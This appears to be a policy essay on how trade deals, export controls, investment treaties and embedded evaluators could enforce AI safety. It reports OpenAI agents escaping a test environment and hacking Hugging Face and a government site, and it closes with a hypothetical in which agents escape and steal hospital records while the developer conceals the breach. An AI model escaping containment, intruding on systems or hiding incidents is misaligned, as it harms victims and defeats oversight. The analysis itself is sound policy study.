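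The clause could still matter. USTR says it will consider Malaysia's commitments under the agreement before it chooses between 18 and 25 per cent, and it could count weak chip controls against Malaysia. But its findings against Malaysia concern industrial planning, cheap government finance, excess capacity linked to non-market economies, and labour protections, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*. Johari said the review had left out semiconductors for now, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. Higher tariffs in 2027 would not be good evidence that the United States was enforcing Article 5.2 unless Washington said so.

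### Controls that need no treaty

The US Commerce Department can restrict the use of American chips abroad without another government's agreement. Its new rule on data centres, released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect three days later, addresses a gap in older controls. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in another country without any chips crossing a border. Malaysia's permit rule covers physical shipments, so it does not apply to such rentals.

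Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains how the rule works:

1. Before it ships advanced chips to a data centre abroad, a supplier has to find out who the centre's customers are and who owns them.
2. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the centre provides, or intends to provide, large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP in total, which about 570 chips rated at 21,000 each would reach. Linked data centres count together.
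3. If the centre will not or cannot identify its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing that it needs a licence.
4. A centre that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies.
5. The Commerce Department decides each application case by case.

The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, if the operator reports certain details. A separate requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid that requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

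These duties are much easier to check than a promise to align. They have a specific threshold and deadline, and they fall on companies that need American chips to stay in business. They also make the supplier and the data centre responsible for finding out about customers. The United States made the same demands of Malaysia as it did of Singapore and Brazil, which have no alignment clause like Malaysia's.

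But unilateral rules have drawbacks that a negotiated clause might reduce. The affected governments had no say in this rule, and the department invited public comments only after releasing it. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the restrictions could cut Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect business to shift towards US companies such as Google and Microsoft, partly because the rule exempts American firms. That exemption is open to the same suspicion of protectionism as labour sanctions are.

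The rule also covers only technology that US law can reach. Johari told data-centre operators that "other chips are fine". If Chinese or other foreign chips become good enough, customers can switch to them. A ban on backfilling is meant to close this gap, which is the best argument for including one in a trade agreement.

The United States has also used export controls on AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The United States did not need foreign governments to cooperate, because Anthropic is American and controlled access to the models. A developer can switch off a model it hosts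 within hours, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip.

Export controls only partly serve AI safety, because they can keep a dangerous capability from some users but do not require anyone to test a model or make it safer. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November rule aims to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Johnson links such controls to fears about hacking and the design of biological weapons.

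### Evidence of chip diversion

The best-known recent case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Press reports cited by Johnson link it to $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. In November 2026, the United States blacklisted several Megaspeed affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It identified three of the blacklisted companies as Malaysian, though Malaysia said only two were. Amir said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments.

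A blacklisting is evidence of serious suspicion, but it is one government's decision and requires no trial. It does not show how many chips smugglers have moved, or whether diversion rose or fell after Malaysia introduced its permits in July 2025. To judge whether diversion changed, researchers would need to know how many advanced chips entered Malaysia and how many are still there.

On 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after the permit rule began, Malaysian minister Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies buying Nvidia's chips, so that officials could record the equipment and check whether anyone later shipped it elsewhere.

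The problem is partly that the permit system relies on exporters to declare their chips, and smugglers hide or misdescribe them. Without a record of the chips that entered the country, customs officers cannot easily notice when some go missing. Peru's timber checks had a similar weakness until inspectors visited the places where the trees had supposedly grown. The equivalent for chips would be to record serial numbers on arrival and visit data centres to confirm that the chips are still running there.

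American companies may well have the missing information, since Nvidia and its distributors know many of their buyers. Yet Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to cooperate and align without requiring the United States to share sales records. A modest clause committing both sides to exchange these records might do more to stop smuggling than Malaysia's promise to copy every American rule, because officials could check shipments against the records.

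### Wassenaar and the US–China truce

Governments coordinated their export controls long before they put them in trade agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement has been the main forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) since 1996. Its more than 40 members agree on lists of items to control and exchange information about sales. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each government decides under its own law whether to approve an export, and no panel can overrule or penalise it.

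Even so, members write the agreed lists into national rules that bind their companies. The European Union, for example, includes them in its regulation on dual-use exports. A common list helps a government that already wants controls, because a neighbour's firms are less likely to take the business its own firms give up. In this respect Wassenaar works like the shared technical standards that can make soft digital provisions effective.

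The arrangement works less well when members disagree, because they decide by consensus and any one of them, including Russia, can block an update. China and Malaysia are not members. Washington imposed its main AI chip controls outside the arrangement, so Article 5.2 has to mention unilateral controls separately from multilateral ones.

The trade truce between the United States and China depends instead on each side's ability to bring back its restrictions if the other breaches the deal, so neither needs a panel to punish a breach. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached the truce on 30 October 2025, four days after the Malaysian deal, and JETRO (2025) reports that the two countries agreed to extend their de-escalation for a year. The United States backed away from tariffs so high that they amounted to an embargo, and China eased its restrictions on supplies that American industry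 needs.

The November 2026 tariff proposals suggest that China's threat of retaliation has some effect. USTR proposed a rate of up to 20 per cent for China, the most the truce allowed, and kept the tariff exemptions the two countries had agreed. It also threatened to raise the rate to 40 per cent if China did not address its complaints. Malaysia has no comparable means of retaliation and could only remind the United States of its promises.

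But a truce of this kind can last only as long as both sides want to keep it. This one was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet in December. The truce also gives each side a reason to bargain with export controls. Less than three months into it, the United States eased its chip policy towards China. The timing does not prove that the truce led to the easing, but a control that a government might give up for a better trade deal is a poor basis for a partner's safety policy.

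## What can investment agreements enforce?

Many foreign investors can claim damages from a government through investor-state arbitration, a remedy that Malaysia lacks in its tariff dispute with the United States. The labour and environmental articles of investment treaties usually lead only to talks between governments. An AI developer can therefore use an investment treaty to challenge a safety rule, but other people can seldom use one to enforce the rule against the developer.

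### Two kinds of promise in one treaty

The model treaty that the United States published in 2012 as a starting point for negotiations contains both kinds of promise. Suppose countries A and B sign it, and a company from A builds a plant in B. B promises to treat the company no worse than a local one (national treatment), to give it fair and equitable treatment, and to pay compensation if it expropriates the plant.

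If B breaks one of these promises, the company can file a claim once six months have passed since the events, after giving B 90 days' notice. The company then appoints one arbitrator, B appoints another, and the two sides try to agree on a third. The tribunal can award money with interest. If the case is heard under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, courts in more than 150 countries must treat the award as a final judgment, although state immunity protects many government assets from seizure.

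Suppose B weakens its pollution law to attract the plant. Under Articles 12 and 13 of the model, each government "shall ensure" that it does not relax its environmental or labour laws to encourage investment. These articles are binding, but the company cannot bring a claim over them. JD Supra's *New US Model Treaty Text* points out that Article 24(1) leaves them out of compulsory arbitration. Article 37, which sends other disputes between the two governments to arbitration, also excludes them. A can only request consultations, and B must respond within 30 days.

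The US government chose this arrangement deliberately. It rejected critics' calls to drop investor-state arbitration or cut it back sharply, according to WilmerHale's *United States to Resume Bilateral Investment Treaty Negotiations*. It strengthened the labour article instead. *Labor provisions in bilateral investment treaties* finds the new article more demanding than the 2004 version, but without the clear duty to maintain ILO standards found in US trade agreements.

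Canada and the United Arab Emirates signed a more recent treaty on 20 November 2025, and it is now in force. The treaty text in the World Trade Institute's *Canada - United Arab Emirates BIT* (2025) requires an investor to first request consultations, in Ottawa or Abu Dhabi depending on whose measure it objects to, and state which kind of claim it intends to bring. The investor can then go to arbitration under Article 26. Canada's traditional clause on lowering standards, which goes back to NAFTA, is much weaker. Under that clause, a government that suspects its partner of relaxing health, safety or environmental rules to attract an investor "may request consultations".

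The new treaty narrows what investors can claim, which makes it harder for them to win damages. Crowell & Moring's *Developments in Canadian Investment Treaty Practice* explains that the treaty ties fair and equitable treatment to customary international law, whereas NAFTA's wording was open-ended. The treaty also builds on a Canadian model that includes mandatory language on responsible business conduct.

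### Three rulings on protective clauses

*Aven v. Costa Rica* is the clearest case of an environmental clause helping a state defeat investors' claims. American investors led by David Aven had begun building a resort on the Pacific coast when the authorities halted the work to protect wetlands and forest. The investors claimed damages under the trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, but the tribunal dismissed their claims in 2018. It read the environmental article in the investment chapter as placing Costa Rica's right to protect the environment above the investors' rights, as long as the authorities acted fairly and did not discriminate.

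Another tribunal might give that article less weight. It protects only environmental measures "otherwise consistent with" the investment chapter, which could mean that it protects a government only when the government has not breached the chapter anyway. Costa Rica also recovered nothing for the damage to the site. The tribunal accepted that a foreign investor can have environmental obligations, but rejected the counterclaim because Costa Rica had not properly set out the facts and the sum it wanted.

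Colombia lost on liability despite having a stronger clause. Eco Oro, a Canadian company, held a gold-mining concession partly in the Santurbán páramo, a high-altitude wetland that supplies drinking water to nearby cities. Colombia banned mining in páramos. Its trade agreement with Canada said that "nothing in this Agreement" prevented necessary environmental measures, provided they were not arbitrary or a disguised restriction on investment.

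In 2021 the majority in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* held that Colombia's mining ban was not an expropriation, but that Colombia had handled the matter so inconsistently that it breached the minimum standard of treatment. It also held that the environmental exception let Colombia keep the ban but did not excuse it from paying compensation. Canada, which had helped write the clause, had told the tribunal that the exception did excuse a state from paying. In a case against Peru, an earlier tribunal had read a similar clause much as the majority did.

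One arbitrator dissented from the finding of a breach, and later tribunals do not have to follow the ruling. Colombia paid no damages, because the tribunal decided in 2024 that Eco Oro had not proved a loss. Even so, a government that relies on this type of exception cannot be sure it will avoid having to pay damages.

Argentina tried to use arbitration against investors. The Spanish company Urbaser held shares in a water and sewerage concession in Greater Buenos Aires, which the province ended in 2006. When the investors sued, Argentina counterclaimed that they had failed to make promised investments and so violated the human right to water. In 2016 the tribunal in *Urbaser v. Argentina* agreed to hear the counterclaim, because the treaty let either side bring a dispute. It also held that companies can have duties under international law, such as a duty not to destroy other people's rights.

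Argentina lost the counterclaim anyway. The tribunal found that the human right to water obliges governments, not companies, to provide water. The company's duty to build pipes came from its concession contract. In 2017, however, Ecuador won about $42 million from the oil company Burlington through counterclaims based on Ecuador's own environmental law. A specific duty in national law or a contract has so far been more useful to governments than a broad international principle.

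### Huawei v. Sweden

No investor is known to have challenged an AI safety rule under an investment treaty. *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*, a spring 2026 survey of technology disputes by the law firm White & Case, discusses such claims only as a future possibility. The closest case is about telecoms equipment.

In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator required companies bidding for 5G frequencies to exclude equipment from the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. Huawei challenged the requirement in the Swedish courts and lost at every level, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Can Sweden's new public procurement legislation mitigate China risk* (2026). In January 2022 Huawei filed for arbitration under a 1982 treaty between Sweden and China. UNCTAD's list of investment cases, *Sweden*, puts the claim at SEK 5.2 billion, or about $569 million.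 Huawei alleges breaches of national treatment and of fair and equitable treatment, and indirect expropriation, which means destroying an investment's value without seizing it.

Cullen International's *Update on 5G security measures across Europe* (2025) reports that in June 2024 the tribunal allowed the European Commission to intervene on how much freedom EU members have to define their own security interests. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records that the hearing ran from 25 November to 5 December 2024. In spring 2026 White & Case described the proceedings as still under way, with no award.

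The case will be only a partial guide to AI safety rules. Sweden excluded suppliers because of where they came from and whom they might have to obey. A rule that required every developer, local or foreign, to pass the same safety test would be easier to defend against a charge of discrimination. But Sweden can invoke national security, a defense that may not cover a rule against chatbots that give bad medical advice.

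Tribunals have treated the security defence inconsistently. India cancelled a satellite-spectrum deal on security grounds and faced two claims over the decision. White & Case reports that the tribunal hearing Deutsche Telekom's claim rejected the defence. The tribunal hearing claims by investors in Devas attributed 60 per cent of the decision to security concerns and reduced the damages. In a third case, a tribunal deferred to Canada's security decision about a telecoms investor.

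Other technology companies have threatened claims. The one most like a dispute over AI regulation involves Coupang, an American online retailer. Its investors say South Korea punished its Korean subsidiary more harshly after a data breach than it punished comparable Korean and Chinese companies. An AI developer could make the same complaint if a regulator shut down its model after an accident but only warned a local rival after a similar accident.

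Governments can also win such cases. *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a divided tribunal rejected claims by American and Canadian investors after Mexico City cancelled their contract for a taxi-hailing and payment system. A company may not need a treaty to get compensation. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court ordered the state to compensate the network operator TDC NET for having to remove Huawei equipment.

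### How a developer could challenge an AI safety rule

Suppose a foreign developer owns a data centre in country B, and B starts to require licences for powerful AI models. To bring a claim against B, the developer first needs an investment treaty between B and its home country. The United States has no such treaty with China or most of western Europe. A company can sometimes invest through a subsidiary in a country that does have one, but a tribunal may reject the claim if the company restructured its ownership after foreseeing the dispute, as happened when the tobacco company Philip Morris sued Australia.

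The developer also needs an investment in B. A data centre clearly counts, but a company that only sells access to its model over the internet from abroad may have no investment there for the treaty to protect. A company also cannot sue its own government under an investment treaty, so Anthropic could not have used one to challenge the American order that made it withdraw two models in June 2026.

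**B refuses the licence.** The developer would probably argue that B had treated it unfairly, by giving no reasons or changing the criteria halfway through, or that B had licensed a similar local model. The argument about local models could be a problem even for a neutral rule, because if B regulates only models above a certain size and every model that large is foreign, the rule affects only foreign developers. B would answer that smaller local models pose different risks, so the companies are not in like circumstances.

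Losing such a case can be expensive. Tanzania cancelled a Swedish company's sugar-cane and ethanol project because of its expected effect on wildlife. According to UNCTAD, the tribunal awarded $164.6 million in 2022, more than three times the $52 million the company said it had invested. If B refuses a licence to a developer that has not yet built anything, the developer would usually have a weaker claim, since many treaties protect only existing investments. But American and Canadian treaties often extend national treatment to companies still trying to enter the market.

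**B orders a pause.** The developer could claim indirect expropriation if the pause destroyed most of the value of its business. Tribunals seldom treat a short interruption as expropriation, because the owner gets the business back. An AI developer might reply that a year's pause would make its model obsolete. The US model treaty helps B because, under one of its annexes, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare, including safety, are expropriations only "in rare circumstances".

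Germany's decision to close its nuclear plants by 2022 is a useful comparison because the government was also shutting down a technology it considered too dangerous. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion, and UNCTAD records a settlement of €1.425 billion. The settlement does not establish that Germany breached the treaty, and Germany's constitutional court had already required compensation. But the plants had operated legally for decades under German licences, and a developer that had built a data centre relying on a recent licence could make a similar argument.

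**B makes the developer open its model to inspectors.** A model's weights are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and leaking them could ruin the company. The US model treaty forbids governments to require an investor "to transfer a particular technology" or other proprietary knowledge to someone in their territory. The developer would argue that giving weights to a government laboratory is such a transfer. B would reply that inspectors who test a model on the developer's own computers receive no technology. That defence would be much stronger if B kept no copy and punished officials who leaked information. A source-code clause in a trade agreement could add a second legal problem.

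In all three situations, B might also rely on a security exception. The US model treaty lets a government take measures that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, which leaves most of the judgement to the government. The exception would suit a consumer safety rule less well than a rule against AI models that help people build biological weapons. Where a treaty has no such exception, B's best protection is probably to publish its criteria, apply them equally, give reasons and allow an appeal. Costa Rica succeeded partly because the tribunal judged that its officials had acted fairly.

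EU legislation would not by itself protect a member state from investment treaty claims. In a May 2026 opinion on the proposed EU Cybersecurity Act, the arbitration scholar Christoph Schreuer argues that member states would still owe compensation to Chinese investors if the act made them break their investment treaties. EU Reporter's *EU Cybersecurity Act could expose member states to costly investment treaty claims* (2026) notes that every EU member except Ireland has such a treaty with China. The law firm that filed Huawei's claim commissioned the opinion, so it is not neutral, but its central point is the standard international law rule that a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaching a treaty. The same reasoning would apply to EU rules on AI.

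If the developer won, it would normally receive money, but B would not have to repeal its rule. A rich government could pay and keep the rule, while a poorer one might abandon it as soon as the developer threatened to sue. Researchers struggle to count these retreats because governments rarely announce them.

### Making safety duties count

Drafters could make treaty protection depend on safe conduct. Many treaties already protect only investments that comply with local law, and in 2006 a tribunal refused to hear the Spanish company Inceysa's case against El Salvador because the company had won its contract by fraud. These conditions usually cover how an investment began, not how the owner later ran it. A draft treaty in the World Trade Institute's collection would also let a government deny protection to an investor that seriously breaches a specific binding obligation in the treaty. Under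 a clause like that, a developer that hid dangerous test results could lose its right to sue, though this would do little to deter a developer that never expected to sue.

Direct obligations on investors have a similar weakness, because a government can normally raise a breach only as a counterclaim, after the investor has started a case, and only if the treaty allows counterclaims. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) considers the binding labour duties in some African agreements a novelty worth exploring. An AI version could require developers to test their models and report serious incidents. To be useful against a developer that never starts a case, the treaty would need to let the government, or people the developer had harmed, bring a claim first.

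A carve-out removes a subject from investor-state arbitration. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, lets its members exclude claims against tobacco controls, and a similar clause could cover AI safety rules. After *Eco Oro*, the clause should bar the claim itself, because one that only permits the rule may still leave the government owing compensation. Companies would object that a government could label almost any restriction on a foreign rival "AI safety". Limiting the carve-out to rules that apply equally to local developers would partly answer that objection.

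Zandvliet finds that investment treaties restrict new labour laws only if a government has made the investor an explicit promise, so clauses affirming the right to regulate are unnecessary. As these clauses become more common, investors may argue that treaties without them give governments less freedom to regulate. A carve-out for AI in new treaties could weaken a government's defence under its old ones in the same way. Ending the old treaties would not solve this quickly because, as Schreuer points out, most of the EU members' treaties with China protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after termination.

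Governments can avoid many of these problems by putting safety duties in their contracts with individual investors. A company that wants land, electricity or tax relief for a data centre has a reason to accept conditions in return. The contract could require it to let inspectors in, identify its large customers and stop a training run when officially ordered to. If it refused, the government could withdraw the tax relief or go to court without waiting for the company to sue. *Urbaser* supports this approach, because the tribunal found that the duty to build pipes came from the contract and not from human rights law.

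Contracts can bind only companies that want something from the government, and a developer with no local facilities may want nothing. Contracts can also shield investors from new rules, because governments sometimes attract them with a stabilisation clause, a promise that later changes in the law will not apply to them. Zandvliet identifies this as the main way a government can lose its freedom to change labour law. The investment chapter of the trade deal between the UAE and Ecuador includes a stabilisation commitment of up to 15 years, according to HSF Kramer's *A new investment corridor*. A government that made a similar promise to a data-centre owner without excluding AI safety could have to pay compensation for applying safety rules it had not thought of when it signed.

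## How far do the labour and environmental findings apply to AI safety?

There is no public record of a government bringing a formal complaint over an AI safety clause, so any forecast of how such a clause would work in practice has to rely on evidence from other fields. That evidence applies best to penalties on individual companies, because only a few companies build the most capable AI systems and most of them want foreign customers. It applies least where the labour cases relied on a large country pressuring a smaller one, because the strongest AI developers are in the United States and China, the hardest countries to pressure.

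The most consistent labour finding is that clauses with a dispute procedure improve statutes more than conditions at work, and this probably applies to AI safety too. A government can easily pass a law that makes developers report accidents, but it needs staff and access to find out whether they obey. The forest results are more encouraging but harder to apply to AI. Researchers could tell that forest clauses worked because satellites record clearing regardless of what a government reports, and nothing comparable records what happens inside an AI company.

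### The six conditions

The table applies the six conditions for an effective clause to AI.

| Condition | With AI | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage before ratification | Much harder, since the countries to press are the United States and China | Inference from labour deals and the Malaysian case |
| A duty specific enough to check | Harder for "safe" systems, feasible for reporting and access | Evaluators' experience in 2026; inference from Peru's forest annex |
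| A monitor with money and access | Fewer sites to visit, but companies control the evidence | Evaluators' published terms |
| Someone at home who gains and can complain | Harder, though victims abroad may fill part of the gap | Mostly inference |
| A partner whose market matters | Harder for small countries, possible for the EU or a group | Inference |
| A reward or penalty that reaches the right party | Easier, unless the developer has published its model | Inference from Mexico's factory cases |

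Inspection would be easier for the most advanced AI than for factory labour in one respect, because there are fewer companies to inspect. Cambodia's monitors had more than a hundred factories to visit, while an AI inspector might have a dozen companies to watch and could keep staff in each. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* describes AI markets as extraordinarily concentrated, with close ties between cloud services, chip designers and model developers. A developer that ignores a ruling may therefore still depend on a supplier that does business in the complaining country.

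Having so few developers also makes the heaviest penalty, barring a developer, less credible. A car maker can buy tyres from another plant, but a hospital that has built its records system around one AI model can't switch quickly, so a government that barred the model's developer would hurt its own hospitals. It could more easily fine the developer or stop signing new public contracts with it. Neither penalty would do much about a model whose weights the developer has already published for anyone to download.

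A duty to make AI "safe" would be very hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. A trade panel would be unlikely to do better. Peru's forest annex avoided a similar problem by requiring specific actions, such as counting mahogany trees before approving a harvest. An AI provision might require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, keep the logs for two years and admit a named inspector. A company could do all of that and still release a dangerous model, but there would at least be a record to examine.

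Technical thresholds also become outdated quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to the company's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about that, two governments with opposed interests surely would. A duty triggered by an event, such as a break-in at an outside company, should stay relevant longer than one triggered by a model's size or test score.

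Governments could be more motivated to complain about AI harms that cross borders than they are in most labour cases. Garment workers have no vote in the country that would have to complain for them, but if an AI agent in country B breaks into a computer in country A, the victim can ask its own government to complain. California alleges that experimental agents from OpenAI attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company's agents hacked an Australian government website.

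Other harms may take years to appear or be spread so thinly that nobody recognises them. A flaw in a widely used model might lead it to give thousands of people slightly worse medical advice. The best witnesses would be the developer's own employees. They resemble the workers in Mexico's factory cases, but most have no union to file a complaint for them. Rival developers have the lawyers and technical knowledge to file one, but a government would have to take their commercial motives into account.

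### Who can press the United States or China?

The United States got labour reforms from Colombia by holding back a trade agreement that Colombia wanted. Malaysia would have less leverage if it asked the United States to make American developers report AI incidents in return for a trade deal. It depends on the American market, so it would risk far more than it could threaten to withhold.

A larger market such as the EU would have a better chance, and so might a small country that makes something AI companies can't replace. Kushe and Mugdha (2025) point out in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* that AI depends on chips designed in the United States and fabricated in Taiwan. China's restrictions on industrial supplies helped bring the United States to a truce in 2025, so this kind of leverage can work. But a government that withheld chips or chipmaking machines over a safety dispute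 would reduce its exporters' sales and invite retaliation, and most governments with such leverage also rely on the United States for defence.

The two powers might instead accept a reporting duty without coercion at first, because each worries about accidents in the other's laboratories. The duty would then be as likely to collapse as their trade truce.

Institutions inside the United States have acted faster than any trading partner. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem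 every major AI laboratory has identified. A treaty clause would be most useful to a foreign government if the developer's home authorities did nothing, but the foreign government would then have to persuade those same authorities to act.

### Who could be the inspector?

AI companies began to admit outside evaluators on new terms in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

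Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. METR can object publicly to the redactions without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers get much less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

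OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ by organisation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee for the project and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

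Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would matter a great deal to an incident clause, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models. Under terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm. Cambodia's factory monitors, by contrast, could meet workers away from the factory and didn't need the owner to sign off on what workers told them.

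OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

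Redactions can also hide most of the evidence behind a finding. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how the redactions affected them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster.

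Publishing an AI inspector's findings can conflict with protecting sensitive information, a problem labour inspectors rarely face. A list of blocked fire exits would not help a rival clothing maker, but an explanation of why a model is dangerous may help someone build another. A trade agreement could provide for two reports, a public one and a confidential one for technical officials in both countries. If the developer's government refused to share company secrets with a foreign government, an inspector chosen by both governments could read the evidence on the developer's premises and tell the foreign government only whether the company had complied.

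Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Cambodia solved the same problem by giving US export quota only to factories that accepted monitoring. A trade agreement could likewise make inspection a condition of selling advanced AI in the partner's market.

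Private evaluators have the skills for this work, and a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute has more official standing. AI has no established international inspectorate with the ILO's experience. Inspections may also cost more than the small number of companies would lead one to expect. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong or overconfident, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI.

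### What do the security exceptions allow?

Nearly every trade agreement lets a government set its promises aside to protect its security. The model for these exceptions is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) sets out how paragraph (b) allows a government to take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must also concern nuclear materials, concern arms or other supplies for a military, or be taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations".

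The United States argues that the words "it considers" leave the whole decision to the government concerned. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that most other WTO members and every panel to consider the question have disagreed. The first ruling came in April 2019, and three sets of rulings have followed.

| Dispute | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, 2019 | Russia restricted Ukrainian goods in transit | Allowed, because the conflict was an emergency |
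| Qatar v. Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Saudi Arabia kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, and failed to prosecute a pirate channel | First measure allowed, second not |
| Four members v. United States, 2022 | The US put tariffs on steel and aluminium | Not allowed, because global overcapacity was not an emergency of this kind |
| Hong Kong v. United States, 2022 | The US required Hong Kong goods to carry a "China" label | Not allowed, because the tensions were not serious enough |

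The panel in the Russian case decided for itself whether an emergency existed, then gave Russia wide freedom to choose any response with a plausible connection to it. Saudi Arabia failed that test in a case under the equivalent exception for intellectual property, because letting a pirate channel steal football broadcasts did nothing to protect its security.

A ban on selling chips to a military laboratory would fit the GATT's security exception fairly easily. A ban covering every commercial data centre in a country would be harder to defend, and the Hong Kong ruling suggests that political rivalry alone is not enough to justify one. A government that kept out an AI product because it endangered users would more naturally rely on the GATT's separate exception for human life and health, which omits the words "it considers" and lets a panel review whether the ban was necessary and even-handed.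 The GATT covers goods such as chips, while access to a model over the internet would normally fall under the WTO's services agreement, which has a similar security exception.

The United States appealed the 2022 rulings against it to the defunct Appellate Body, so they never became enforceable. In practice, then, the exception lets a powerful country restrict trade more freely than the panels' reasoning would allow.

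AI clauses in regional agreements are subject to those agreements' own exceptions, which are sometimes broader. The exceptions in the CPTPP and the USMCA leave out the three descriptions and cover any measure that a party considers necessary for its essential security interests. The US–Peru agreement, which contains the forest annex, has a footnote requiring a panel to find that the exception applies once a government invokes it. Under that wording, a government could invoke the exception to stop complying with an AI commitment, and a panel could not examine its reasons.

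Incident reporting faces a further difficulty because paragraph (a) of Article XXI lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The paragraph, reproduced in *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post published on the day of the first ruling, has no list of qualifying situations. The rulings since 2019 were decided under paragraph (b) or its equivalent, so the limits they set may not apply to withholding information.

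A government could plausibly withhold a report about a model that finds weaknesses in other countries' software, even though a neighbour would particularly want to hear about accidents involving such a model. Drafters could reduce the problem by requiring a government to say when it is withholding a report and to send the technical details only to the joint inspector.

### One concealed incident under three clauses

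Suppose an AI developer in B has experimental agents that escape from a test environment and copy patient records from a hospital in A. Two days later an engineer sees an alert. The managers close the gap, tell nobody outside the company and carry on training. On day 90 the hospital discovers the intrusion and traces it to the developer.

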